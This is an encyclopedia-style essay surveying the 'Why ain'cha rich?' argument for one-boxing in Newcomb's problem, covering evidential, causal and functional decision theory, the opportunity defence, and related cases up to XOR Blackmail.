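# The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem

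## Newcomb's problem and the argument from wealth

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in the theory of rational choice. An agent must decide whether to take one box or two after someone has predicted her decision and filled the boxes accordingly. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument concludes from this gap in wealth that taking one box is the rational choice. If the argument works, causal decision theory, one of the two leading theories of rational choice, is mistaken, because a person who follows it takes both boxes.

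### The problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing), and she keeps what she finds. Yesterday a highly reliable predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what he did.

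| | He predicted one-boxing | He predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. Martin Gardner brought it to a wide audience in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. The following year, Gardner printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 people who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some way of cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

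The one-boxer reasons that if she takes one box, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen it and she will get the million, whereas if she takes both, he will almost certainly have foreseen that too and she will get only $1,000. The two-boxer compares the rows in each column of the table and sees that the bottom row, taking both boxes, pays $1,000 more in either column. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning.

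Many of Gardner's correspondents tried to block the dominance argument by allowing an agent to use dominance only when the probability of each state of the world is the same whatever she does. Nozick had already rejected this restriction because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that causes both death in one's middle thirties and a bent for scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he signs up for baseball to make an early death less likely. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since who his father is does not depend on his career. He took the case to show that an agent should ask whether her act influences the state of the world, not just whether it is a sign of that state. But he cautioned that a clear case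 cannot by itself settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently.

### Evidential and causal expected value

Philosophers have since turned the two lines of reasoning into general theories. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act expected to cause the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Evidentialists accept EDT and causalists accept CDT.

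Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), states the two theories in a form that isolates the disagreement. Let a circumstance, K, be everything relevant to the payoffs that the agent's present act cannot causally affect. In Newcomb's problem there are two circumstances that matter: the million is in the opaque box, or it is not. Let u(AK) be the utility of doing A in circumstance K, which here is just the number of dollars. The evidential expected value V and the causal expected value U of an act A are then:

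V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(AK)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(AK)

The sums run over all the circumstances, and the formulas differ only in the weights. An evidentialist weights each payoff by how probable the circumstance is given that she does A. A causalist uses the plain probability of the circumstance, the same for every act. (Evidentialists do not themselves define V by way of circumstances, because that notion is a causal one, but their definition gives the same values.)

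Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but grant that weighting each state K by its probability conditional on the act A can look like common sense. An agent who wants to know how well she would do by performing A has reason to look only at the possibilities in which she performs A. It is just as natural to think, as causalists do, that A should make no difference to the weight K gets, because A cannot affect K.

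Suppose now that the predictor is 90% reliable. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer named Erica and a two-boxer named Chloe, spells out what this has to mean: given that the agent takes a certain option, the probability that the predictor foresaw that option is 90%. An overall success rate of 90% would not be enough. A predictor who always guessed "both boxes" could reach that rate in a crowd made up mostly of two-boxers, and his guesses would tell nobody anything. On Gallow's definition the evidential values are:

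V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So one-boxing is ahead by $799,000. For the causal values, let p be the agent's probability, whatever it may be, that the million is in the box:

U(one-box) = $1,000,000 × p

U(two-box) = $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of p. A causalist will therefore take both boxes whether she is nearly sure that the opaque box is empty or nearly sure that it is full.

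EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If his reliability is r for both options, V(one-box) is $1,000,000 × r and V(two-box) is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. The two are equal when r is 0.5005, and EDT favours one-boxing for any higher r. With a predictor who is right 51% of the time, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner found this cutoff for themselves and saw no further puzzle. The cutoff is so low because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. The calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last.

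A few philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, have tried to reconcile evidential decision theory (EDT) with taking both boxes. But most of the literature treats Newcomb's problem as a case where EDT and causal decision theory conflict, and the argument from wealth depends on that conflict.

### From a taunt to an argument

The argument takes its name from David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which grew out of a talk he gave in November 1978. Lewis was a two-boxer, and he was repeating a question that one-boxers put to people like him, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He answered that there had never been a million for him to take. Before Lewis's paper, Nozick had found several two-boxers among Gardner's correspondents who lamented that rational people would do worse than irrational ones but still meant to take both boxes.

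A taunt needs premises before anyone can assess it. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, supplied some in the course of defending EDT against a counterexample by Frank Arntzenius. As Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports it, their argument has four steps, which come to this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers take home more on average than two-boxers do.
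2. Anyone who understands the problem can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing is, foreseeably, the option that pays better.
4. So a person who follows CDT is bound to pick the option that foreseeably pays worse.

Ahmed and Price argue that if everyone knows in advance that the choice causal decision theory rules out will do better on average, then that choice is the rational one.

The word "foreseeably" is essential because sensible choices often turn out badly. Someone who declines a winning lottery ticket has made no mistake if she had no way of knowing it would win, whereas the two-boxer is accused of making a choice she could foresee would leave her poorer. The appeal to averages addresses the related excuse that she was merely unlucky. A two-boxer might leave with $1,001,000 if the predictor errs, but Erica, in Gallow's dialogue, asks Chloe to imagine making the same choice over and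 over. As they play more rounds, it becomes nearly certain that Erica's average will be near $900,000 and Chloe's near $101,000. Erica holds that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, so she thinks she can judge the single choice by its nearly certain long-run results.

Wells thinks that an argument in terms of expected return cannot move a causalist at all. As he sets it out, one-boxing uniquely maximises expected return, and an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return, so one-boxing is uniquely rational. But the expected returns, $900,000 and $101,000, are averages computed with probabilities conditional on the act, which makes them evidential expected values. The second premise therefore amounts to the claim that a rational agent maximises V, which the causalist denies. She can also define expected return with P(K) in place of P(K |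 A), as Chloe does, and then two-boxing has the higher return by $1,000.

The economist William Bamberger had made a similar point in a letter to Gardner. He wrote that the one-boxer compares the average payoff of people who take one box with the average payoff of people who take two, rather than computing what one individual would get from each option. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz raises the objection against the version of the argument in Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it on the evidence she has when she chooses. Schwarz replies that judging a choice by its foreseeable payoff in this sense is already judging it by EDT's standard.

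The charge seems right as far as it goes. A causalist can accept the first three steps of Ahmed and Price's argument. She can also accept the fourth if "pays worse" means only that people who choose as she does end up with less. But she rejects the inference from these steps to the conclusion that her choice is irrational. To persuade her, an evidentialist needs a reason for that inference that doesn't just restate EDT.

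Wells offers the evidentialist a better version of the argument, although he argues that it fails too. He imagines two agents, Eva and Casey, who face Newcomb's problem every month for many months. To keep the repetition from changing the problem, he stipulates that each of them always believes the decision is a one-off and remembers nothing of earlier rounds. Eva one-boxes and makes $1,000,000 nearly every time. Casey two-boxes and nearly always makes $1,000. The argument is then an inference to the best explanation. Agents who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem are richer, on average, than agents who follow CDT, and the evidentialist concludes that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice, because this best explains the difference.

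The first premise follows from the description of the case. It is a claim about bank balances that uses no disputed notion of expected return, and causalists accept it. The dispute is therefore about the second premise. A chess player's long record of wins is good evidence that she plays well, even if we have not settled what good play consists in. It stops being good evidence if we learn that she only played beginners. Similarly, Eva's wealth is evidence of good decisions unless something else explains it better. Evidentialists and causalists can argue about whether something does without assuming their own theories.

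Even if the argument from wealth succeeded, it would count against CDT more than it supported EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that one-boxing is also rational on theories other than EDT. Functional decision theory, for example, recommends it for different reasons. One-boxers' wealth is therefore not evidence for any one of these theories over the others.

### The evidentialist case at its strongest

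In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) thinks the appeal to returns is probably the most popular argument for one-boxing. Its popularity is easier to understand when one tries to excuse the two-boxer. In most cases where a sensible person ends up poorer than a foolish one, an excuse is easy to find.

Isaac Asimov told Gardner that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture in favour of free will, and that he would willingly give up a million dollars to make it. An empty box would be no evidence that he chose badly, because he would have made the gesture he wanted to make. The causalist cannot defend her choice this way. She wants money, as the one-boxer does, and her whole case for taking the second box is that it contains another thousand dollars.

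The two-boxer cannot plead ignorance either. Some one-boxers who wrote to Gardner supposed that their opponents were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that the two-boxer fully expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Lewis conceded the same for his side when he wrote that two-boxers "did not plead surprise". So she wants to be rich, and she is equally confident that people who take both boxes do not become rich and that people who take one box do. Erica adds that the two of them face the same choice, by which she means that they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. If that is right, they differ only in what they decide.

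Ahmed grants the two-boxer her central claim that, whatever the opaque box contains, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than she would have got by taking one. On Schwarz's account of the 2014 book, Ahmed considers this irrelevant. He holds that causalists have an intuition that a rational agent should care how things would have gone had she acted otherwise, and that they cling to it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such considerations do better. Schwarz answers that the evidentialist also relies on a bare intuition, that what matters is how things will be if one does act otherwise, and gives up a guaranteed $1,000 because of it. That is a fair reply to the charge of relying on intuition, but a causalist who denies that Eva chose better than Casey still has to explain the million-dollar difference between them.

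## The causalist reply that the riches were never on offer

Causalists reply that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor offered them less, not because they chose badly. Nearly every one-boxer has a full opaque box, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while nearly every two-boxer has an empty one, so she is choosing between nothing and $1,000. Ahmed calls this reply the "opportunity defence" of CDT.

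Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays richly for the irrational behaviour he predicts, only irrational people will do well. Lewis endorsed this but disliked the word "reward", which suggests that the irrational choice brings about the prize. He instead used "pre-reward" for a prize put in place before the choice, based on a prediction of that choice.

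Gibbard and Harper also used an example in which both boxes are transparent to show that evidentialists already accept something similar. In Gallow's retelling, Erica and Chloe each find the box that might have held the million empty. A third contestant, Fred, sees a million in his and still leaves the $1,000 behind. Fred goes home far richer than either of them, yet Erica agrees that he chose badly. Chloe asks why Erica's own riches should count as evidence of rationality if Fred's do not. Erica answers, as Ahmed does in his 2014 book, that she and Fred had different evidence and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

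It isn't obvious that Erica and Chloe faced the same choice. In answering another of Ahmed's complaints, Weatherson points out that a causalist in Newcomb's problem thinks the opaque box is empty and an evidentialist thinks it is full, because each has a good idea of what she will do. Erica could say that she and Chloe still share the probabilities conditional on each act. But those are the probabilities that EDT uses, so her test for "the same choice" would come from her own theory.

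James Joyce presents the reply as a conversation in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). A psychologist has already put a million dollars in a person's bank account if he expects her to refuse a further $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the million, while Rachel gets only the $1,000. Rachel explains that she knew she wasn't the type the psychologist expects to refuse, so she had good reason to think $1,000 was the most she could get. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were that type, Rachel says that of course she does, but that this is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

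In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this exchange and thinks Rachel misdescribes her envy. The predictor pays people who choose one box however they arrive at that choice, so Rachel can envy only Irene's choice. Rachel's best answer is that her wish is about the time before the prediction. Causalists agree that at that point it would pay to become someone who takes one box, since that would influence the prediction, but by the time Rachel chooses, it is too late.

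### Blue eyes and rich rooms

Wells illustrates the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but yesterday an observer looked at the agent and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. Otherwise he left it empty. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue ends up rich even though she forgoes $1,000 every month, while Green ends up poor even though she could not have done better. EDT also recommends that both take two boxes, because an agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice.

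Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and predicts one-boxing if and only if the scan finds a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with E usually get a chance at a million, and people without it usually don't. Wells argues that this difference in opportunity explains Eva's wealth better than the hypothesis that she chose well.

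An evidentialist will object that Blue knows the colour of her eyes, whereas Eva doesn't know whether she has E. Eva's choice is therefore evidence about her brain, and so about what is in the box. This difference is why EDT treats the two cases differently. But Wells is trying to explain why one group is richer than another, and for that it seems enough that the money went to people with a certain trait that their choices did not give them.

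Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, put the same point in terms of rooms. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that holds more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers in one that holds $1,000. Over time, people who choose unwisely in rich rooms will end up with more than people who choose wisely in poor ones. But in their Semi-Frustrater case, where every room holds the same total, Spencer and Wells take the poorer agents to have chosen irrationally.

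Schwarz thinks practical rationality consists in making the best of one's situation, so he rejects the view in Ahmed's 2014 book that it is irrelevant how the agent would have fared by choosing differently. He imagines hosting a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but nobody would count this in favour of CDT. Comparing people's results is relevant only if they faced the same choice.

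Schwarz and Ahmed disagree about which choices count as the same. Schwarz would hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the opaque box, in which case two-boxers always do $1,000 better. Ahmed would sort choices by what the agent knows when she decides, and one-boxers do better on that basis. He acknowledges in a footnote that two-boxers come out ahead among repetitions where the contents stay the same, but objects that nobody can justify singling out those repetitions without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but adds that Ahmed has no neutral justification for his own way of sorting them either, and concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments between decision rules always beg the question.

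### Lewis's question about common ground

Lewis asked whether one-boxers must accept the opportunity reply or could consistently reject it. He hoped everyone could agree, whatever their view of rationality, that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, but he reported with regret that the obvious argument for this fails.

In this argument, the predictor changes his policy. In Newcomb's problem he rewards in advance the choice that is irrational according to CDT. Now he will leave a million if and only if he predicts the choice that is irrational according to EDT, whichever that is. If neither choice is irrational according to EDT, he will never leave it. He is as reliable as before, and the subject knows his policy. If this were possible, evidentialists could expect to end up poor and would need the opportunity reply themselves.

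Lewis proved that it is impossible. Let M be the proposition that the million is there, A₁ that the subject takes one box, and A₂ that she takes both. C(M | A₁) is her credence, or degree of belief, in M given that she takes one box. Since the certain prize is a thousandth of the uncertain one, EDT favours one-boxing exactly when C(M | A₁) is greater than C(M | A₂) + 0.001. That leaves three cases:

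1. C(M | A₁) < C(M | A₂) + 0.001. EDT calls one-boxing irrational, so the predictor pre-rewards it. But then C(M | A₁) is close to 1 and C(M | A₂) is close to 0, which contradicts the inequality.
2. C(M | A₁) = C(M | A₂) + 0.001. The choices tie, so EDT calls neither irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. But then both credences are close to 0, and they cannot differ by 0.001 if the subject is sure enough of his policy.
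3. C(M | A₁) > C(M | A₂) + 0.001. EDT calls two-boxing irrational, so the predictor pre-rewards it. But then C(M | A₁) is close to 0 and C(M | A₂) is close to 1, which is again a contradiction.

If the predictor convinces the subject that people who make a certain choice get a million, that choice becomes good news and is therefore rational by EDT. So he can make people rich for choices that are irrational by EDT only if they don't expect the money.

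Lewis therefore concludes that "it's a standoff". Two-boxers can consistently say that one-boxers' wealth proves nothing about rationality, and one-boxers can consistently deny it. They can deny it because, on their conception of rationality, nobody can be sure while choosing that the irrational choice will bring a fortune and the rational one will not.

Fred was rich even though EDT calls his choice irrational, so he may look like a counterexample. But once he sees the million, he knows he can have it whichever choice he makes, so he cannot expect the irrational choice alone to bring it. Someone watching many rounds of the game could still foresee that people like Fred will do better, so the evidentialist has to insist that what matters is what the agent herself can foresee when she chooses.

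Lewis also answered an objection to his first case. Some people suggested to him that the new problem is possible after all and that EDT recommends taking both boxes in it. They imagined a subject who is certain she will do whatever is rational according to EDT. She infers that the million isn't there for her, so she takes both boxes for the thousand. Her credence that she will take one box is then zero, so C(M | A₁) is undefined and the contradiction disappears. Lewis replied that a person who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. She must be uncertain about her credences, her desires or the standard of rationality she will conform to, and he thought the last was most plausible here. If she is certain, she has no decision left to make, and it no longer makes sense to ask which of her options is rational according to EDT.

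### The objectively better option

A standoff gives the causalist a defence but not a positive argument. Spencer and Wells want an argument for two-boxing that doesn't appeal to expected value. They don't think the usual dominance reasoning works, because they think it is sometimes rational to choose a causally dominated option. They start instead from an option's actual value, the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it.

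An agent usually cannot use actual value as a guide. Suppose she can take one of three boxes, and knows that the middle one holds $9, one of the others holds $10, and the last is empty. The $10 box is the best, but she doesn't know which it is, so the rational choice is the middle box. Spencer and Wells hold that actual value can guide an agent only if she has "stable access" to it. She must be in a position to know that a particular option has the highest actual value, and must still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses it.

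They add the second condition because knowledge of this kind can undermine itself. In another of their cases, two middle boxes hold $9 each, and one of two outside boxes holds $10. A reliable predictor has put the $10 in the outside-right box if he expected a choice from the left-hand pair, and in the outside-left box if he expected a choice from the right-hand pair. An agent who expects to take the middle-left box can infer that the $10 is in the outside-right box. But if she supposes that she will take that box instead, she has reason to think it is empty, so she should settle for $9.

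In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't know whether two-boxing would get her $1,000 or $1,001,000. She does know that it would get her $1,000 more than one-boxing, and she still knows this if she supposes that she will two-box. Spencer and Wells's Objective Argument is then short:

1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one option has the highest actual value, she is rationally required to choose it.
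2. In Newcomb's problem she has stable access to the fact that two-boxing has the highest actual value.
3. So she is rationally required to two-box.

Ahmed had thought the best argument for two-boxing relied on a stronger principle, that it is irrational to choose an option when you know some identifiable alternative would leave you better off, given your situation. He offered a counterexample to the corresponding principle for sequences of choices, and argued that nobody has a good reason to accept one principle without the other. Spencer and Wells reply that they need neither principle. Their own cases refute the principle for single choices, and what an agent has stable access to can depend on whether she makes one choice or several.

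If a one-boxer accepts that people should take the objectively best option when it can guide them, she has to deny that actual value measures what is objectively best. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells a different measure, which they call "e-actual value". It is the evidential expected value an option would have if the agent knew every fact whose probability does not depend on what she chooses. The contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so one-boxing is objectively best by this measure.

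Spencer and Wells find the suggestion coherent but hard to believe. They imagine an agent who can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box he expects her not to take, or $50 in each if he expects her to take the envelope. Suppose the $100 is in box A. Surely she objectively ought to take box A, but on Ahmed's measure she ought to take the envelope, since her taking box A would be evidence that it was empty. This result is awkward for the one-boxer, but he has already denied that the objectively best choice in Newcomb's problem is the one that would get the agent more money, and he might deny it here too.

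### Did the two-boxer have a chance at the million?

Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* also attacks the claim that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's cases from the free will debate, in which people seem responsible for what they do although someone stood ready to stop them doing anything else. In Ahmed's first case, Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern, N*, without which Jones will not decide within the next few seconds to press the button for McCain. If N* appeared, Black would make Jones vote for Obama. N* never appears, and Jones votes for Obama as he always meant to. Philosophers who use such cases typically hold that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

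Ahmed then changes the case so that Black interferes with the voting machine instead of Jones's brain. If the chip detects N*, Black reprograms the machine so that either button records a vote for Obama. Jones can now press the McCain button, but he still has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.

Finally, the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing, but if the chip detects N*, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this, presses the Obama button and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing the McCain button corresponds to one-boxing. CDT recommends the Obama button, and EDT recommends the McCain button if Jones thinks N* appears in fewer than 99.9% of people who press the Obama button. As with the voting machine, Jones could have pressed the McCain button but could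 not have done so without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones did have an opportunity to get the million.

The causalist can reply that whether someone has an opportunity depends on what would have happened if they had chosen differently, with everything the choice does not influence held fixed. In the money case the chip found no N*, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed the McCain button. Ahmed concedes this. But in that sense of "opportunity", Jones could have voted for McCain in the voting case, because the chip had also found no N* and Black was not interfering. Ahmed therefore concludes only that anyone who says Black deprived Jones of an opportunity in the voting case cannot use the opportunity reply in the money case.

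A causalist can accept that, because CDT doesn't commit her to the usual verdict about Frankfurt's cases. Ahmed challenges her with an example from William MacAskill, in which the transparent box contains a stick of gum and the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both. Many people will share that reaction, but the example raises the stakes of the original problem without changing its structure, and it's hard to see why a committed two-boxer should trust her intuition more here.

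Jones's case also raises a question about when he deliberates. Ahmed cites a brain-imaging experiment in which brain activity predicted, about seven seconds in advance, which of two buttons a subject would press. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) requires that the agent have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier deliberation might causally influence the prediction. Jones's case seems to fail this requirement, since he may do most of his thinking before the chip finds anything. Ahmed considers the related worry that under CDT Jones should keep waiting in the hope that N* appears. He answers that a causalist who eventually gives up and presses the Obama button still ends up with $1,000 and can't complain that she had no chance at the million.

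Neal defends two-boxing in realistic versions of the problem, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only fairly accurate. But he thinks that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, and her choice may lead the predictor to fill the box. In that case, Neal argues, CDT itself recommends one-boxing. A two-boxer could no longer say that the contents were settled regardless of her choice.

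### Wealth held and wealth created

Adam Bales argued in 2018 that the dispute over wealth ends in deadlock. He imagines people who know their own hair colour choosing between two buttons, marked "black" and "blonde". Black-haired people get $1,000,000 for pressing "black", blonde-haired people get $100 for pressing "blonde", and anyone who presses the other button gets nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, people who press "black" average $990,000 and people who press "blonde" average $99. Yet a blonde-haired person who pressed "black" would get nothing.

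Bales infers that a comparison of wealth is fair only if the agents' circumstances are alike except for their decisions and what those decisions make a difference to. Both sides can accept this condition, but they disagree about what "making a difference" means. On the causalist's account it means causing, so the contents of the opaque box should be the same for both agents, and the comparison in Newcomb's problem is unfair. If it means providing evidence, the contents may differ and the comparison is fair. So the argument from wealth refutes CDT only if one has already rejected the causalist's account.

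Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden offer a case meant to avoid this reply. A perfect predictor fills three crates, and people who take crate A average $1,000,000 while those who take crate C get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that CDT nonetheless leads a self-aware agent to take C. Anyone who takes C had three empty crates in front of her, so C does no better than the others even when the causalist holds the contents fixed. They conclude that here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the causalist has no comparison on which her choice does better. Bales replies that the causalist doesn't need one, because C also does no worse on the causal comparison, and to condemn C one must reject that comparison and, with it, CDT.

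Gallow looks for a causalist account of how rationality and riches are connected. Chloe's early attempts compare agents over a single long run in which they have equal opportunities, but she can't find one that works when the predictor's reliability depends on how she chooses. She decides instead to let each agent keep her own long run and to ask how much wealth her choices create there. For a choice between two options, A and B, the wealth that A creates is:

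Σ P(K | A) · [u(AK) − u(BK)]

Chloe uses the same probabilities as Erica, but averages the difference between the two options in each circumstance. By this measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000. Chloe compares Erica to someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. That person's wealth is weak evidence of how well she invests.

Erica illustrates a drawback of the proposal with a game involving two envelopes. Envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is 90% reliable. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. People who take Y get $20, but X would have given them $90 on average, so they squander $70. Chloe follows her rule and takes X, so she averages half as much as Erica. She accepts this and says that being rational can make a person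 poor.

Erica suggests measuring each woman's earnings by how much her fortune grew, which would put Erica far ahead. Chloe asks her to suppose that the predictor had paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before. Erica agrees that this would be the same game in every relevant respect, but now leaving the $1,000 adds nothing to her fortune, while taking it adds $1,000 to Chloe's. Erica still thinks she deserves credit for the million. She admits that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million to be there, but she thinks it is enough that her choice was evidence that the million was there.

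## How functional decision theorists use the argument

Evidentialists use the argument to defend the claim that one-boxing is rational. Functional decision theorists use it more generally, to judge theories of rational choice by how well off their followers end up. They think both EDT and CDT fail this test, and they propose functional decision theory to replace them.

### How the theory works

According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will show 7336 too. The displays agree because both depend on the same arithmetic, not because one causes the other. Yudkowsky and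 Soares call this "subjunctive dependence".

They think Newcomb's predictor is like the second calculator. To forecast the agent's choice he needs some model of how she decides, and an accurate model will reach the answer that she reaches. His forecast therefore depends on her decision procedure, even though her act cannot influence it. An agent who follows FDT reasons in three steps:

1. She lists the possible outputs of the procedure she is running, which here are "one-box" and "two-box".
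2. For each output, she imagines that the procedure produces it. She adjusts everything that depends on the output, which includes the prediction as well as her own act, and leaves the rest of the world alone.
3. She adopts the output with the best average result.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, "one-box" averages $990,000 and "two-box" $11,000, so she takes one box.

EDT yields the same two figures, but in form FDT is closer to CDT. Write do(X = a) for the supposition that something sets X to a and changes only what depends on X. If u is the payoff and E its expected value, the three theories tell an agent to maximise:

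EDT: E(u | act = a)

CDT: E(u | do(act = a))

FDT: E(u | do(output of the procedure = a))

FDT and EDT give different recommendations in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT recommends against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An agent who follows FDT smokes, as a causalist does. The lesion isn't a model of anyone's reasoning, so she has no reason to imagine it changing with her decision.

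Yudkowsky and Soares defend this distinction by supposing that a causalist can bind herself in advance, either to take one box or to give up smoking. She would readily bind herself to take one box, because doing so influences the prediction, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that has no effect on whether she gets cancer. They infer that the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice, although CDT and standard EDT each treat them alike.

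### Winning as the standard

The approach goes back to the blog post in which Yudkowsky answered Joyce's Rachel. His slogan there was "Rational agents should WIN." He proposed to look at who leaves with the most money and work out from that what is reasonable, instead of starting with an account of reasonable choice and then asking whether reasonable people get rich. He added that an AI able to rewrite its own code would make itself a one-boxer if it foresaw Newcomb's problem. At the time he had published no theory to go with the slogan, and said that writing one up would take a small book.

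In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares set out FDT and defend it mainly on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want. The obvious causalist answer is that taking both boxes dominates, but they reply that every theory has its own version of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if one holds the prediction fixed while varying the act, but switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer if one instead holds fixed the fact that the prediction nearly always matches the act. They conclude that dominance cannot settle the dispute and that it is better to judge theories by the utility their followers achieve. They also suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and find it strange to think that parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

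Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) brought FDT to a mainstream philosophy journal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's employer, had announced an earlier version in *New paper* (2017), which claimed that FDT beats all earlier theories "in utility gained" in every problem considered. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also appeals to intuition. Because philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, it looks for cases in which nearly everyone will agree that a rival theory gives bad advice.

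### Two cases against the rivals

Functional decision theorists argue against both evidential and causal decision theory with cases such as Newcomb's problem with open boxes, a version of the example in which Fred saw the million and still left $1,000 behind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Evidentialists and causalists would both take the extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so they almost always find the large box empty and go home with $1,000.

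An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000. If her decision procedure outputs "one-box" when she sees the large box full, she gets the million 99% of the time and otherwise finds the large box empty and takes the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. If it outputs "two-box", the average is $11,000. Although she can already see the million when she makes this calculation, she imagines taking both boxes as a world in which she would probably have seen an empty box.

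Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange, but point out that an evidentialist in this game would pay for a blindfold. If she couldn't see into the large box, she would take it alone, and the predictor would fill it. They also compare the game to a problem of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds someone dying in the desert, but will take her to the city only if the driver expects her to pay $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is safe in the city, neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to pay. The driver is very good at detecting lies, and so leaves followers of either theory to die. Many people think it rational to pay the driver but irrational to leave the $1,000 in the box, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure. They suspect that the framing misleads people, partly because not paying means betraying someone who saved your life. But if gratitude explains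 why people would pay, their willingness to pay is no evidence about what self-interest requires, so this explanation could just as well support the causalist.

XOR Blackmail, which Soares devised with Benja Fallenstein, is a case against EDT alone. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. Suppose it arrives, the predictor is infallible, and the prior chance of termites was 1% (an illustrative figure).

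| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

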